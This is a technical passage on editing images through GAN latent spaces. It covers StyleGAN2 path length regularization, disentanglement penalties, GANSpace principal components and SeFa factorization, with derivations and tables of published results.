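Let σ₁ to σ₅₁₂ be the singular values of J. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so rotating it changes nothing, and ‖Jᵀy‖ has the same distribution as

√( σ₁²g₁² + … + σ₅₁₂²g₅₁₂² )

where the gᵢ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. At any one code, then, the penalty depends only on the singular values.

In an appendix, Karras and colleagues show that the penalty is lowest when all the singular values are equal. Their argument is that a random Gaussian vector with many entries has almost the same length every time. With 512 entries, the length is about √512, or 22.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. If every singular value σᵢ equals a/√512, then ‖Jᵀy‖ is always close to a.

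The result doesn't actually depend on having many dimensions. Expanding the square gives

Σσᵢ² − 2a·E‖Jᵀy‖ + a²

For a fixed total Σσᵢ², only the middle term depends on how the total is divided among the directions. Because the square root is concave, an equal division maximizes the average length E‖Jᵀy‖ and so minimizes the penalty.

If the singular values of J were all equal, and had the same value at every code, g would scale the length of every curve by the same constant. This is because the image produced along a path u(t) in W moves at speed ‖J·u′(t)‖, which would equal that constant times ‖u′(t)‖. A straight line in W would therefore produce the shortest route between its two end images that stays among images the generator can make, since any shorter route would have to come from a curve in W shorter than a straight line. A morph between two similar faces could then no longer detour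 through very different ones.

Path length here is measured by pixel differences. Recolouring a large background changes many more pixel values than closing the eyes, so an exact solution would devote more of W to the background. Such a solution might also be unable to represent faces at all. A flat sheet of paper can be rolled into a tube without stretching, but it can't cover a ball, and the set of realistic images may be curved like the ball. Karras and colleagues say only that pushing the generator toward this ideal is useful.

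The penalty also does not ensure that an editing direction has the same effect everywhere, even if equal steps in latent space change the image by equal amounts. For example, suppose a generator has one latent number w and outputs a shape with brightness cos w and width sin w. Its only singular value is 1 at every w, which is what the penalty favours. But a small step changes almost only the width near w = 0, and almost only the brightness near w = π/2.

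Training also applies the penalty only at codes that the mapping network produces, so it does not directly smooth the missing corners of W.

### How strongly it equalizes directions

The penalty combines two goals, the same overall scale at every code and the same amount of change in every direction. Their relative weight follows from a short calculation. Let m = √(Σσᵢ²), a measure of the overall size of J. When many singular values contribute, ‖Jᵀy‖ has a mean of about m and a variance of about Σσᵢ⁴/(2Σσᵢ²). The penalty at one code is therefore approximately

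(m − a)² + Σσᵢ⁴ / (2Σσᵢ²)

where the left term measures the error in scale and the right term grows as the singular values become more unequal. With a = 22.6, the values are as follows.

| Singular values of J | Scale term | Inequality term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 equal to 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half equal to 1.4, half to 0.2 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 50 equal to 3.2, the other 462 equal to 0 | 0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
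| All 512 equal to 1.1 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 5.7 |

If half of the directions have seven times the effect of the other half, the penalty rises by only 0.46. A 3% error in the overall scale raises it by the same amount, and a 10% error raises it more than having nine out of ten directions do nothing. So the penalty mainly evens out the scale from one code to the next, and only weakly equalizes the directions at a single code.

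Measurements by Karras and colleagues are consistent with this. They computed the singular values of J at random codes for generators trained with and without the penalty. The values were closer together in the generators trained with the penalty, particularly for cars, but still unequal.

Kelkar and Anastasio (2021), in *Prior Image-Constrained Reconstruction using Style-Based Generative Models*, derive a similar simplification differently. They reconstruct medical images from incomplete scanner measurements, and their proof requires a smoothness assumption about StyleGAN2. A standard concentration inequality implies that ‖Jᵀy‖ stays close to m when y has many entries, so they replace the penalty with the average of (m − a)², which has no inequality term.

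They also estimated how much m varies. For a StyleGAN2 trained on brain scans, a was about 80.1, and m typically deviated from it by about 16.7, or 21%. This may be an overestimate for ordinary images, because they gave each layer of the synthesis network its own random code, which produces more unusual combinations than normal use. Even so, the result suggests that training doesn't fully equalize the scale either.

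### What it changed in StyleGAN2

Karras and colleagues built StyleGAN2 by adding changes to StyleGAN one at a time, which gives a direct comparison with and without the penalty.

| | Faces (FFHQ), without | Faces, with | Cars (LSUN Car), without | Cars, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 4.38 | 4.34 | 2.83 | 3.43 |
| PPL (lower is better) | 158.0 | 122.5 | 981.6 | 651.2 |
| Precision (higher is better) | 0.719 | 0.715 | 0.688 | 0.697 |
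| Recall (higher is better) | 0.427 | 0.418 | 0.493 | 0.452 |

Path length fell by 22% on faces, and FID barely changed. On cars, path length fell by 34%, but FID got 21% worse and recall dropped, so the smoother generator covered less of the variety in the photographs. Karras and colleagues see this as a trade-off for datasets that are less structured than FFHQ, where every face is aligned and centred.

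The penalty accounts for only part of StyleGAN2's smoothness. Path length on cars fell from 1484.5 in the original StyleGAN to 415.5 in the final StyleGAN2. The penalty contributed 330 of that 1069-point drop, about half as much as the switch from AdaIN to demodulation. Path length also varied with architecture. It ranged from 125 to 269 on faces and from 316 to 981 on cars when Karras and colleagues compared nine combinations of generator and discriminator architectures.

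The penalty doesn't always stop path length from rising late in training. For cats, a StyleGAN2 snapshot with an FID of 8.53 had a path length of 387, but by the time FID had improved to 6.93, path length was back up to 439. For cars, path length fell slightly over the same stage, from 437 to 416.

In practice, path length regularization makes it easier to invert StyleGAN2, that is, to find the code w that produces a given image. Karras and colleagues start from the average code and adjust w and the noise inputs for 1,000 steps to match the target. This recovered almost perfect copies of images that StyleGAN2 had generated. When they inverted the original StyleGAN's own images, the copies were often reasonably close but had different backgrounds, even though a matching code must exist. Copies of real photographs still differed visibly from the originals with StyleGAN2, because the search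 stays in W instead of using W+.

Karras and colleagues credit the smoother mapping for this improvement. Conmy, Mukherjee and Schönlieb (2021), in *StyleGAN-Induced Data-Driven Regularization for Inverse Problems*, chose StyleGAN2 for this reason when they built a method for filling in missing parts of photographs and sharpening low-resolution ones. However, the test by Karras and colleagues compares the two complete systems, so it doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

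### Penalties aimed at disentanglement itself

Better inversion and a lower PPL help with editing, but neither shows that a direction controls only one factor. In a rotated version of the first toy generator, one coordinate changes only brightness and the other only width. Path length regularization gives this version the same penalty as the original because both have singular values of 10 and 5. Other researchers have proposed penalties that depend on the coordinate axes, so that each coordinate might control a single factor.

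Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, start from the idea that the effect of one coordinate should not depend on the others. For a single output number G, the mixed second derivative

H_ij = ∂²G / ∂zᵢ∂zⱼ

measures how much the effect of zᵢ changes as zⱼ changes. They penalize the sum of H_ij² over all pairs with i ≠ j. An image layer has many output numbers, so they compute this sum for each one and use the largest.

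Calculating every second derivative would be slow. Peebles and colleagues instead draw random vectors v whose entries are all +1 or −1, and use the identity

Var(vᵀHv) = 2 Σ_{i≠j} H_ij²

Each entry of v is +1 or −1, so the diagonal entries of H add the same amount to vᵀHv for every v, and only the off-diagonal entries affect its variance. The program approximates vᵀHv by (G(z + εv) − 2G(z) + G(z − εv))/ε² with ε = 0.1, and two random vectors are usually enough.

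They tested the penalty on a progressive GAN with a latent code of only 12 numbers. One dataset contains 50,000 photographs and 50,000 outline drawings of shoes. After fine-tuning with the penalty, one coordinate switched the image between drawing and photograph, always when its value was close to zero. Before fine-tuning, no coordinate did this reliably. Another dataset, CLEVR-Simple, shows computer-generated objects that vary in colour, shape, and horizontal and vertical position. On this dataset, the penalty left six of the 12 coordinates with almost no effect. In a version where one property varies, only one coordinate stayed active.

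Switching off coordinates in this way is convenient when nobody knows how many factors a dataset has, but it happens partly because of a loophole in the penalty. A coordinate that has no effect has zero mixed derivatives, so it adds nothing to the penalty.

The Hessian Penalty can also be zero for an entangled generator. If the toy generator's table of derivatives were the same at every code, all its second derivatives would be zero, even if its coordinates mixed brightness and width. Conversely, a perfectly disentangled generator can have a high penalty. Moving a cube changes pixel values by amounts that depend on its colour, so position and colour interact in pixel space even when each has its own coordinate. Peebles and colleagues call their penalty a "weak prior" and don't expect perfect results. On scenes with two objects, one coordinate controlled the colours of both, although the two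 colours vary independently in the data.

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*, penalize overlap between the changes that different coordinates cause. Column i of the Jacobian, Jᵢ, is the change in the output per unit of zᵢ. Their penalty, OroJaR, is

Σ_{i≠j} (Jᵢ·Jⱼ)²

and they add it up over several layers of the generator. It is zero when the columns are perpendicular, and they can have any length. Path length regularization, by contrast, favours perpendicular columns of equal length. But when all the lengths are equal, every rotation of the coordinates also has perpendicular columns, and no set of axes stands out.

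OroJaR can distinguish the two versions of the toy generator. With the original coordinates, the columns are (6, −4) and (8, 3), and their dot product is 6 × 8 + (−4) × 3 = 36. With the rotated coordinates, it is 0. OroJaR fails on the other toy example, where the perpendicular directions mix brightness and width, because it would favour this mixture.

Wei and colleagues compared both penalties on the same progressive GAN. Variation predictability (VP) measures how well a network can identify which coordinate changed between two images.

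| Dataset | Penalty | FID (lower is better) | PPL (lower is better) | VP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes and drawings | None | 10.8 | 3154.1 | 15.5 |
| Shoes and drawings | Hessian Penalty | 17.3 | 554.1 | 28.6 |
| Shoes and drawings | OroJaR | 16.1 | 236.7 | 32.3 |
| CLEVR-Simple, one object | None | 3.8 | 64.5 | 27.2 |
| CLEVR-Simple, one object | Hessian Penalty | 6.1 | 39.7 | 71.3 |
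| CLEVR-Simple, one object | OroJaR | 4.9 | 6.7 | 76.9 |
| CLEVR-Complex, two objects | None | 5.5 | 84.4 | 25.5 |
| CLEVR-Complex, two objects | Hessian Penalty | 7.1 | 74.7 | 42.9 |
| CLEVR-Complex, two objects | OroJaR | 10.7 | 10.4 | 48.8 |

OroJaR has the best VP and PPL on all three datasets, and both penalties make FID worse. VP is an imperfect measure of disentanglement, because a coordinate that always changes colour and shape together is also easy to recognize. The images are still consistent with the ranking. On the two-object scenes, OroJaR changed one object's shape without affecting the other object, whereas the Hessian Penalty often changed both. Wei and colleagues think this is because the Hessian Penalty treats each output number separately, while a change in shape or size involves many pixels at once.

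Part of the gain doesn't require retraining. SeFa, which computes editing directions from the weights of a trained generator, raised VP on CLEVR-Simple from 27.2 to 58.4. It helped much less on the two-object scenes, where VP rose from 25.5 to 30.9.

All these datasets are much simpler than photographs of faces. Both teams also used their penalties to find directions for rotation, zoom and colour in BigGAN, a large generator of everyday objects and animals, while keeping its weights fixed. Peebles and colleagues note that their directions were not completely clean, since an extreme zoom on a golden retriever could change the background substantially. For lighting and background removal, some of BigGAN's own coordinates worked better than the directions they learned.

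### What later generators kept

*Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020) adapts StyleGAN2 to small datasets by randomly altering the images that the discriminator sees. This method, StyleGAN2-ADA, requires no change to the architecture or loss, so it can keep both the mapping network and path length regularization. The paper also tries a shallower mapping network, on the reasoning that it needs fewer images to train, but altering the images worked significantly better.

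StyleGAN3 adopted a shallower mapping network and turned path length regularization off. StyleGAN3 was designed to make details move with the objects they belong to. In StyleGAN2 animations, hair and fur often seem glued to the screen while the head moves underneath. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* argues that the regularization encourages this, because moving a finely textured surface by even one pixel changes many pixel values. Turning the regularization back on worsened FID from 4.62 to 5.00 in one version of StyleGAN3 and from 4.50 to 5.98 in the other.

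Oddly, the details scored slightly higher for consistency under movement. The StyleGAN3 team suspects this was because the images had become blurrier. They suggest that a better penalty would encourage neighbouring features to move together instead of discouraging all movement.

Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022), in *StyleGAN-XL*, extended StyleGAN3 to ImageNet, a collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of objects and animals. They brought path length regularization back because it helps with inversion. Applied from the start, it made training unstable and sometimes caused it to diverge, so they switched it on only after the first 200,000 images. (For comparison, the StyleGAN2 discriminator for faces saw 25 million.)

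Sauer and colleagues also kept the mapping network because they consider an intermediate latent space essential for editing. They reduced z from 512 dimensions to 64 but left w at 512. By one estimate, ImageNet photographs vary along about 40 dimensions, and they argue that a 512-dimensional z makes the mapping network's task needlessly hard early in training. They train the mapping network only in the first stage, when the generator produces images of 16 × 16 pixels, then freeze it while they add layers for higher resolutions. The distribution of codes in W is therefore fixed before the generator produces any fine detail.

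## GANSpace: principal components as editing directions

*GANSpace* (Härkönen et al., 2020) showed that principal component analysis, a standard statistical tool, finds usable editing directions in a trained generator within minutes, without labels or retraining. This is useful because most people who want to edit images start with a trained generator and don't want to retrain it.

### Principal component analysis

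Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions along which a cloud of points spreads out most. It starts from the covariance matrix, which has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. Suppose that a latent space had only two coordinates, with this covariance matrix:

| | coordinate 1 | coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| coordinate 1 | 5 | 3 |
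| coordinate 2 | 3 | 5 |

Along a direction n = (n₁, n₂) of length 1, the variance is

5n₁² + 2·3·n₁n₂ + 5n₂² = 5 + 6n₁n₂

The variance along either axis is 5. Along the diagonal (1, 1), scaled to unit length, n₁n₂ is ½ and the variance is 8. Along the other diagonal, (1, −1), the variance is 2. No direction has a variance above 8 or below 2, because n₁n₂ always lies between −½ and ½. The two diagonals are the principal components, and the (1, 1) diagonal accounts for 80% of the total variance of 10. Positions along the two diagonals are uncorrelated, whereas the original coordinates have a correlation of 3/5.

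The procedure is the same with 512 coordinates. The first component is the direction with the largest variance, and each later component is the direction with the largest variance among those perpendicular to all earlier ones.

PCA is useless in Z, where every direction has a variance of 1. In W the distribution is learned, so the variances can differ.

### From random codes to sliders

For StyleGAN, Härkönen and colleagues draw a million random codes z, pass each through the mapping network to get w, and run PCA on the results. The components become the columns of a matrix V, in order of decreasing variance. An edit is then

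w′ = w + Vx

where x holds one number per component. All of these are zero until the user moves a slider, which counts in standard deviations. The computation takes about two minutes on a good desktop computer. The ten or so largest components work within about two standard deviations of the centre, beyond which images become unrealistic. Some later ones tolerate far more. An edit for face roundness, from component 37, still works at 20.

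This procedure measures how widely the codes spread in W without using the images, and that spread need not match how much the images vary. For example, doubling coordinate 1 of every w and halving the weights that multiply it in the synthesis network would leave every image unchanged. But in the example above, the largest component would then move the two original coordinates in a ratio of 1 to 0.7 instead of equally. StyleGAN2's path length penalty gives a weak reason to expect that spread in W tracks change in the image, but GANSpace also works on the original StyleGAN, which was trained without the penalty. Experiments show that the components are useful, but the method does not guarantee it.

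BigGAN has no mapping network, so its latent distribution is isotropic. Härkönen and colleagues instead fix the class of object, run random codes through BigGAN's first linear layer, and apply PCA to the activations there. If sample j has latent code zⱼ and position xⱼ along some component, they carry that component back to the latent space by finding the vector u that minimizes

Σⱼ ‖u·xⱼ − zⱼ‖²

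The solution is u = Σⱼ xⱼzⱼ / Σⱼ xⱼ². Codes with large positive coordinates xⱼ on the component move u toward themselves, and codes with negative coordinates move it away. The user then edits z by adding multiples of these vectors u, one for each component. PCA on later layers gave less useful controls. In StyleGAN, too, PCA on the synthesis network's activations worked less well than PCA in W.

GANSpace found the same BigGAN components for every class it tested. This is expected at a linear layer, where changing the class only adds a constant to the activations and does not change their covariance. More interestingly, the components also had similar effects across classes. Component 6 controlled zoom for every class, although the effects of some later components differed. One that made images bluer might produce a winter scene for one class and a night scene for another.

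### Restricting an edit to some layers

The largest components often mix factors. In StyleGAN2 faces, the first component, v₀, changes mainly gender, whereas v₁ both turns the head and changes gender. Härkönen and colleagues separate the two effects by adding v₁ to w only in layers 0 to 2, an edit written E(v₁, 0–2). This turns the head with less change in gender and identity. Similarly, v₄ changes lighting, age and hairstyle, but applied only in layers 5 to 17, it changes mostly lighting. Component v₁₀, applied in layers 7 and 8, controls hair colour.

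This works because StyleGAN's layers separate factors by scale, as the style mixing experiments showed. BigGAN also feeds its latent code into several layers, so the same method works there, although Härkönen and colleagues found its layers more entangled than StyleGAN's.

Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano (2026), in *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering*, measured how image properties are divided among layers, using images whose properties were known. They trained a StyleGAN2 on 10,080 pictures of objects in three painting styles, and a separate network to convert pictures into W+ codes. They then calculated how much information each layer's code carries about each property. Shape and illumination were in layers 0 to 5, gloss in layer 6, painting style in layer 8, and colour in layers 9 to 15. Restricting an edit to certain layers can therefore separate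 gloss from colour, but not shape from illumination, because those two use the same layers.

### How much a person still has to do

GANSpace computes the components without labels, but a person then has to look at them, choose which layers to edit and name the result. StyleGAN2's 18 layers allow 171 contiguous ranges of layers, so the first 20 components give 3,420 possible edits, most of which are not useful. Härkönen and colleagues built an interface with sliders for this search, and they describe the naming as an optional, one-time effort.

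GANSpace requires much less human effort than InterFaceGAN, and that effort comes at the end instead of the beginning. Users only have to recognize an edit when they see it, so they can discover factors they didn't expect. But they still have to search for clean edits by hand, and the published examples are hand-picked.

In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) tested the components without this selection. They gave 138 people between one and ten unlabelled sliders, each controlling one of the largest components of StyleGAN2 faces, and asked them to turn one random face into another. Each additional slider raised the number of actions by an estimated 19% and cut the odds of a higher interpretability rating by about a third. Of the 78 people who suggested improvements, 35% wanted labels. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders. Some of the difficulty would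 presumably remain even if each slider controlled exactly one factor, because ten sliders are a lot to handle.

*CLIP2StyleGAN* (Femiani, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) automates the naming with CLIP, a model trained on images and their accompanying text from the internet. It applies PCA to CLIP's representations of face photographs, searches for words that match each direction, and transfers the named directions to StyleGAN. Nobody has to inspect the directions, but the names ultimately come from text that people wrote.

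### What the components show about W

In every generator that Härkönen and colleagues examined, large changes in geometry and viewpoint occurred only in roughly the first 20 components. Later components kept the layout and changed appearance, background and details. For faces, the only geometric changes were rotations, all within the first three components. No component moved the face sideways, because the FFHQ photographs are all aligned.

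The first 100 components account for 85% of the variance in W for faces, and the first 200 for 92.5%. Härkönen and colleagues tested what the rest contribute by keeping only the first K components of random codes and generating the faces again. With K = 100, the faces retained nearly all of their overall appearance. The other 412 components made small adjustments to shape and tone.

GANSpace also tests whether the positions along different components are independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. For each pair of components, the mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing one position reduces uncertainty about the other, was between 0 and 0.3 bits. The uncertainty in a single position was between 6.9 and 8.7 bits.

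By that comparison the positions are very nearly independent, but a result of up to 0.3 bits is also compatible with the missing corners that the mapping network is supposed to create. If two coordinates are spread evenly over a square with one quadrant removed, their mutual information is only 0.25 bits.

The distribution of each position, taken alone, had a single peak. Härkönen and colleagues found no separate clusters in W, although they had thought it might contain some, for instance for faces with and without glasses. They call the distributions non-Gaussian, but the histograms look Gaussian, and some asymmetry appears only on a logarithmic scale.

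Much of that asymmetry probably comes from the mapping network's last operation, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.2. Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, reverse this by multiplying negative numbers by 5, after which a Gaussian fits the codes well. Zhu, Abdal and colleagues (2020), in *Improved StyleGAN Embedding*, found that 219 of the 512 principal coordinates passed a test for normality after the same correction. Faces generated from a Gaussian fitted to the corrected codes had an FID of 3.28, close to StyleGAN2's own 2.81, whereas a Gaussian fitted directly in W gave an FID of 76.63. So even a slight departure from a Gaussian greatly affects the synthesis network's output, probably because such a Gaussian produces strongly negative values that the mapping network almost never does.

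### Eight components against eight random directions

To show that the principal components are special, Härkönen and colleagues took one latent code from a StyleGAN2 model trained on cats and replaced some of its coordinates with random values.

| Coordinates | Fix these 8, randomize the other 504 | Randomize these 8, fix the other 504 |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 principal components | Pose and camera stay, appearance changes | Appearance stays, pose and camera change |
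| 8 random directions | Almost everything changes | Almost nothing changes |

Differences in variance explain part of this contrast. Eight random directions out of 512 carry about 1.6% of the total variance on average, so randomizing them should have little effect. The first eight components carry far more, but that doesn't explain why they control the pose and so little of the cat's colour and markings. This separation is the main finding, and it is less clean for aligned datasets, where the photographs vary little in pose and the first few components also change identity.

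### Edits that bring something else along

Restricting an edit to certain layers did not remove all entanglement. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and making it more family-oriented put it in woods or on a city street. Härkönen and colleagues suspect this reflects the backgrounds in car advertisements. Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. At the male extreme, the gender edit tended to put a microphone in front of the person.

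Other edits worked only on certain faces. An edit that adds wrinkles to adults had no significant effect on a child, and makeup edits had little or no effect on men. Härkönen and colleagues also combined the gender component v₀ with v₁₈, which controls age, moving the gender component by up to three standard deviations. Every combination worked except a "masculine child".

That exception has two possible explanations. The code for a masculine child may lie in a region of W that the synthesis network was never trained on. Or such codes may occur in training, but the synthesis network has learned to generate something else for them because the discriminator would reject images of masculine children. In the second case, W is not fully disentangled, since the effect of v₀ depends on age. The mutual information is too coarse to distinguish between the two explanations.

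Härkönen and colleagues compared their edits with supervised ones, including InterFaceGAN's directions for faces, but only by placing images side by side. They found the closest matches by hand in their own interface. Many looked similar, though GANSpace's edits tended to be slightly more entangled, and one also removed the person's microphone and some hair. This comparison shows that PCA can find edits of the same general kind, but not how often those edits are disentangled. Later numerical comparisons, such as those with SeFa, are better evidence on that.

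### Why the largest variance need not be one factor

Suppose the two coordinates in the covariance example are already disentangled, with coordinate 1 controlling age and coordinate 2 controlling glasses. Their correlation of 0.6 means that older faces usually have glasses. PCA returns the diagonals instead of these two directions. Its largest component makes a face older and adds glasses, and the other makes it older and removes them, so both are entangled. PCA has to mix factors that are correlated in W because positions along its components are always uncorrelated.

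PCA can also mix uncorrelated factors. If both coordinates had a variance of 5 and no covariance, every direction would have a variance of 5, so PCA could return any pair of orthogonal directions instead of the axes. When the variances are nearly equal, sampling noise determines which directions it returns.

Independent component analysis (ICA) can solve this second problem in some cases. Suppose two independent coordinates are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated, so PCA could return the diagonals instead of the original axes. But the sum and difference are not independent, because the difference must be 0 whenever the sum is 2. ICA typically rescales the data to equal variance in every direction, then picks the rotation that makes the coordinates least Gaussian. Mixtures of independent quantities tend to look more Gaussian than the quantities themselves,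 so ICA recovers the original axes in this example.

In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) replaced PCA with ICA in GANSpace. They generated 1,000 faces, applied one randomly chosen edit to each, and computed FID between the original and edited images. Edit strength was random, up to 3 in either direction in one test and up to 6 in another. The results for StyleGAN2 were as follows.

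| Method | Components | FID, strength up to 3 | FID, strength up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 500 | 25.26 | 33.33 |
| ICA | 20 | 25.48 | 35.16 |
| ICA | 100 | 20.13 | 25.43 |

ICA was slightly worse than PCA with 20 components and clearly better with 100. On a lightweight GAN, the two methods never differed by more than 0.6 points.

These scores are weak evidence about disentanglement. FID here measures how far the edits move the images from the originals, so an edit that did nothing would score a perfect 0. The methods also used different numbers of components. Palaev and colleagues judged disentanglement only by eye and found the ICA edits cleaner and more varied. They list brightness and background among the directions GANSpace had missed, but Härkönen and colleagues had already reported an edit for lightness and background, which uses component v₈ in a single layer.

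ICA also can't separate Gaussian components, because an isotropic Gaussian looks the same under any rotation. This is a problem in W, where the codes are close to Gaussian apart from the effect of the mapping network's last operation. The components ICA finds may partly reflect that operation, which acts on each of the 512 coordinates separately and has no evident connection with age or pose. ICA also doesn't separate age from glasses in the example above, because correlated factors are not independent. *OptGAN* (2022) applies ICA to a generator's weights instead of its codes, on the argument that uncorrelated components are not enough for precise control.

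### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies use GANSpace's components mostly as a baseline or a way to compress the latent space. *DragGANSpace* (Odendaal, Kaushik and Halverson, 2025) combines PCA with DragGAN, which lets a user drag points in an image and then searches W+ for a code that produces the result. Tests on a StyleGAN2 trained on dogs showed that a search restricted to principal components can still produce the edit, but whether it is faster depends on the settings. With a large step size and codes for three layers, keeping 256 components cut the search from 44 iterations to 19. With a medium step size, the ordinary search took 17 iterations, fewer than any version with PCA. With the smallest step size, the ordinary search took 126 iterations, while no PCA version finished within the limit of 150.

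Instead of using one set of components for the entire space, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGandr*, divided the codes of a StyleGAN2 trained on wild animals into neighbourhoods and ran PCA within each. Six local components reproduced the codes more accurately than eight global ones. But when 15 people tried to recreate target images with eight components of each kind, accuracy was about the same, and the local version took more time and more actions. Participants found both versions somewhat opaque, and several complained of sliders that changed more than one feature or overlapped with each other.

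*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) studies multimodal language models' priors about how images look, which requires controls with clear meanings. It describes GANSpace's directions as "sometimes recognizable" but often entangled, and instead uses SliderSpace, a method for finding named controls in diffusion models.

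## Closed-form factorization: reading directions from the weights

*Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2021) introduces SeFa, short for semantic factorization, which computes editing directions from a trained generator's weights in less than a second. The method is closed-form, meaning that a standard matrix calculation gives the directions without further training. SeFa also needs no latent codes, whereas GANSpace finds its directions by drawing a million of them and measuring how they spread out.

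### The largest effect on the first step

Most GAN generators start by applying an affine map to the latent code:

y = Az + b

where A is a learned matrix and b a learned bias vector. An edit with direction n and strength α turns y into

A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn

The added term αAn doesn't contain z, so at this stage the edit is the same for every image. Shen and Zhou conclude that A must hold much of what the generator knows about how images vary. If An is zero, the edit has no effect on the image. They look for the opposite extreme, the direction of length 1 that makes An as long as possible:

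maximize ‖An‖² subject to nᵀn = 1

With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

AᵀAn = λn

So n must be an eigenvector of AᵀA, a direction that this matrix stretches without turning. Since n has unit length, multiplying both sides of AᵀAn = λn by nᵀ shows that ‖An‖² equals the eigenvalue λ. The best direction is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and SeFa returns the eigenvectors in descending order of eigenvalue.

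For example, if A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), then AᵀA has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its unit eigenvectors point along (1, 1), with eigenvalue 9, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. A triples the length of a step along (1, 1) and leaves a step along (1, −1) unchanged. For a unit step n along either coordinate axis, ‖An‖² is 5.

The square roots of the eigenvalues, 3 and 1, are the singular values of A. SeFa thus treats the first layer as if it were the whole generator and finds the singular directions of its Jacobian. These are always perpendicular, so SeFa would fail on the toy generator with this same matrix, because its brightness and width directions are not perpendicular.

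### Stacking StyleGAN's layers

Each StyleGAN layer ℓ has its own affine map from w to its style, and so its own matrix A_ℓ. Shen and Zhou choose some layers and stack their matrices into one tall matrix A. Squared lengths add up, which gives

‖An‖² = Σ_ℓ ‖A_ℓn‖²

SeFa then finds the direction that produces the largest total change in the styles of the chosen layers. Layers with more feature maps or larger weights have more influence on the result. The calculation does not use the mapping network.

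Shen and Zhou found directions by analysing the bottom layers (0 and 1), the middle layers (2 to 5) and the top layers (6 and up) separately.

| Dataset | Bottom layers | Middle layers | Top layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Rotation | Shape | Colour |
| Cats | Posture | Zoom | Hair colour |
| Anime faces | Pose | Eye size | Painting style |
| Churches | Vertical position | Exterior shape | Wall colour |
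| Streetscapes | Viewpoint | Trees | Weather |

Much of this order probably comes from the layers, as it does in style mixing. A copy of the SeFa code hosted on Hugging Face adds the direction to w only in the chosen layers, so even a random direction in the top layers would mostly change colours and textures. SeFa's contribution is to choose among the 512 dimensions within a level.

To see whether people could make sense of the results, Shen and Zhou took the top 50 directions at each level for these five datasets and applied them to 2,000 images per dataset. They asked ten annotators how many directions caused an obvious change and how many were semantically meaningful. The paper prints the answers as fractions such as 16/22, and its caption gives the number with an obvious change on top and the number with a meaning below. On that reading, people found meaning in directions that changed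 nothing obvious. No numerator in the table is larger than its denominator, so the caption almost certainly has the two swapped. Corrected and added up over the datasets, the counts are:

| Layers | Directions tested | Obvious change | Meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 250 | 61 | 60 |
| Middle | 250 | 120 | 93 |
| Top | 250 | 220 | 170 |

Few directions in the bottom layers have an obvious effect, but people could interpret nearly all of those that do. In the top layers, the number of meaningful directions out of 50 ranges across datasets from 15 for streetscapes to 48 for churches. A meaningful direction can still be entangled, and the study did not compare these directions with random ones.

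### Gaps in the derivation

To find k directions at once, Shen and Zhou maximize the sum of ‖An_i‖², with the only constraint that each n_i has length 1. The sum is largest when every n_i is the top eigenvector, which is useless because it gives the same direction k times. In the example above, using (1, 1) twice gives 9 + 9 = 18, whereas the two different eigenvectors give 9 + 1 = 10. Shen and Zhou pick different eigenvectors so that the directions are distinguishable, which is sensible but does not follow from the optimization.

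*GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli, 2020) arrives at the same directions and does require them to be perpendicular. This requirement still doesn't single out the eigenvectors if only the sum counts, because the two coordinate axes in the example also give 5 + 5 = 10. The eigenvectors follow only from choosing perpendicular directions one at a time, as PCA does.

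A more serious problem is that a large An does not guarantee a large change in the image, because later layers can amplify some parts of y and ignore others. If An is zero, however, the image is guaranteed not to change.

SeFa's directions depend partly on the arbitrary scale the network uses for each style value. In StyleGAN2, for example, the convolutions use a style value s_i only in the product s_i·u_ijk, where u_ijk are the filter weights. Multiplying one row of A and the matching bias by 10 and dividing the corresponding filter weights by 10 therefore leaves the images exactly the same, but it changes SeFa's directions. Doing this to the first row of the example matrix turns the top direction from (1, 1) to roughly (2, 1).

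The code on Hugging Face removes this dependence by scaling every row of A to length 1 before computing the eigenvectors, a step that the paper does not mention. According to *OptGAN*, implementations of SeFa usually normalize A. This changes what SeFa maximizes, because every style value then counts equally, however strongly w affects it. The top direction becomes the one best aligned with the rows overall. For example, a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) becomes the identity, which has no preferred direction, even though one coordinate had three times the effect of the other. The result still does not depend on what the later layers do with the styles.

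### Weights against samples

For StyleGAN, GANSpace computes directions only from the distribution of the codes w, while SeFa computes them only from the weights A, so the two methods can rank directions in opposite orders. Suppose A has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the codes are uncorrelated, with variance 1 along coordinate 1 and 16 along coordinate 2. GANSpace then ranks coordinate 2 first, and SeFa ranks coordinate 1 first.

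| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ‖An‖², used by unnormalized SeFa | 9 | 1 | Coordinate 1 |
| Variance of the codes, used by GANSpace | 1 | 16 | Coordinate 2 |
| Variance of y | 9 | 16 | Coordinate 2 |

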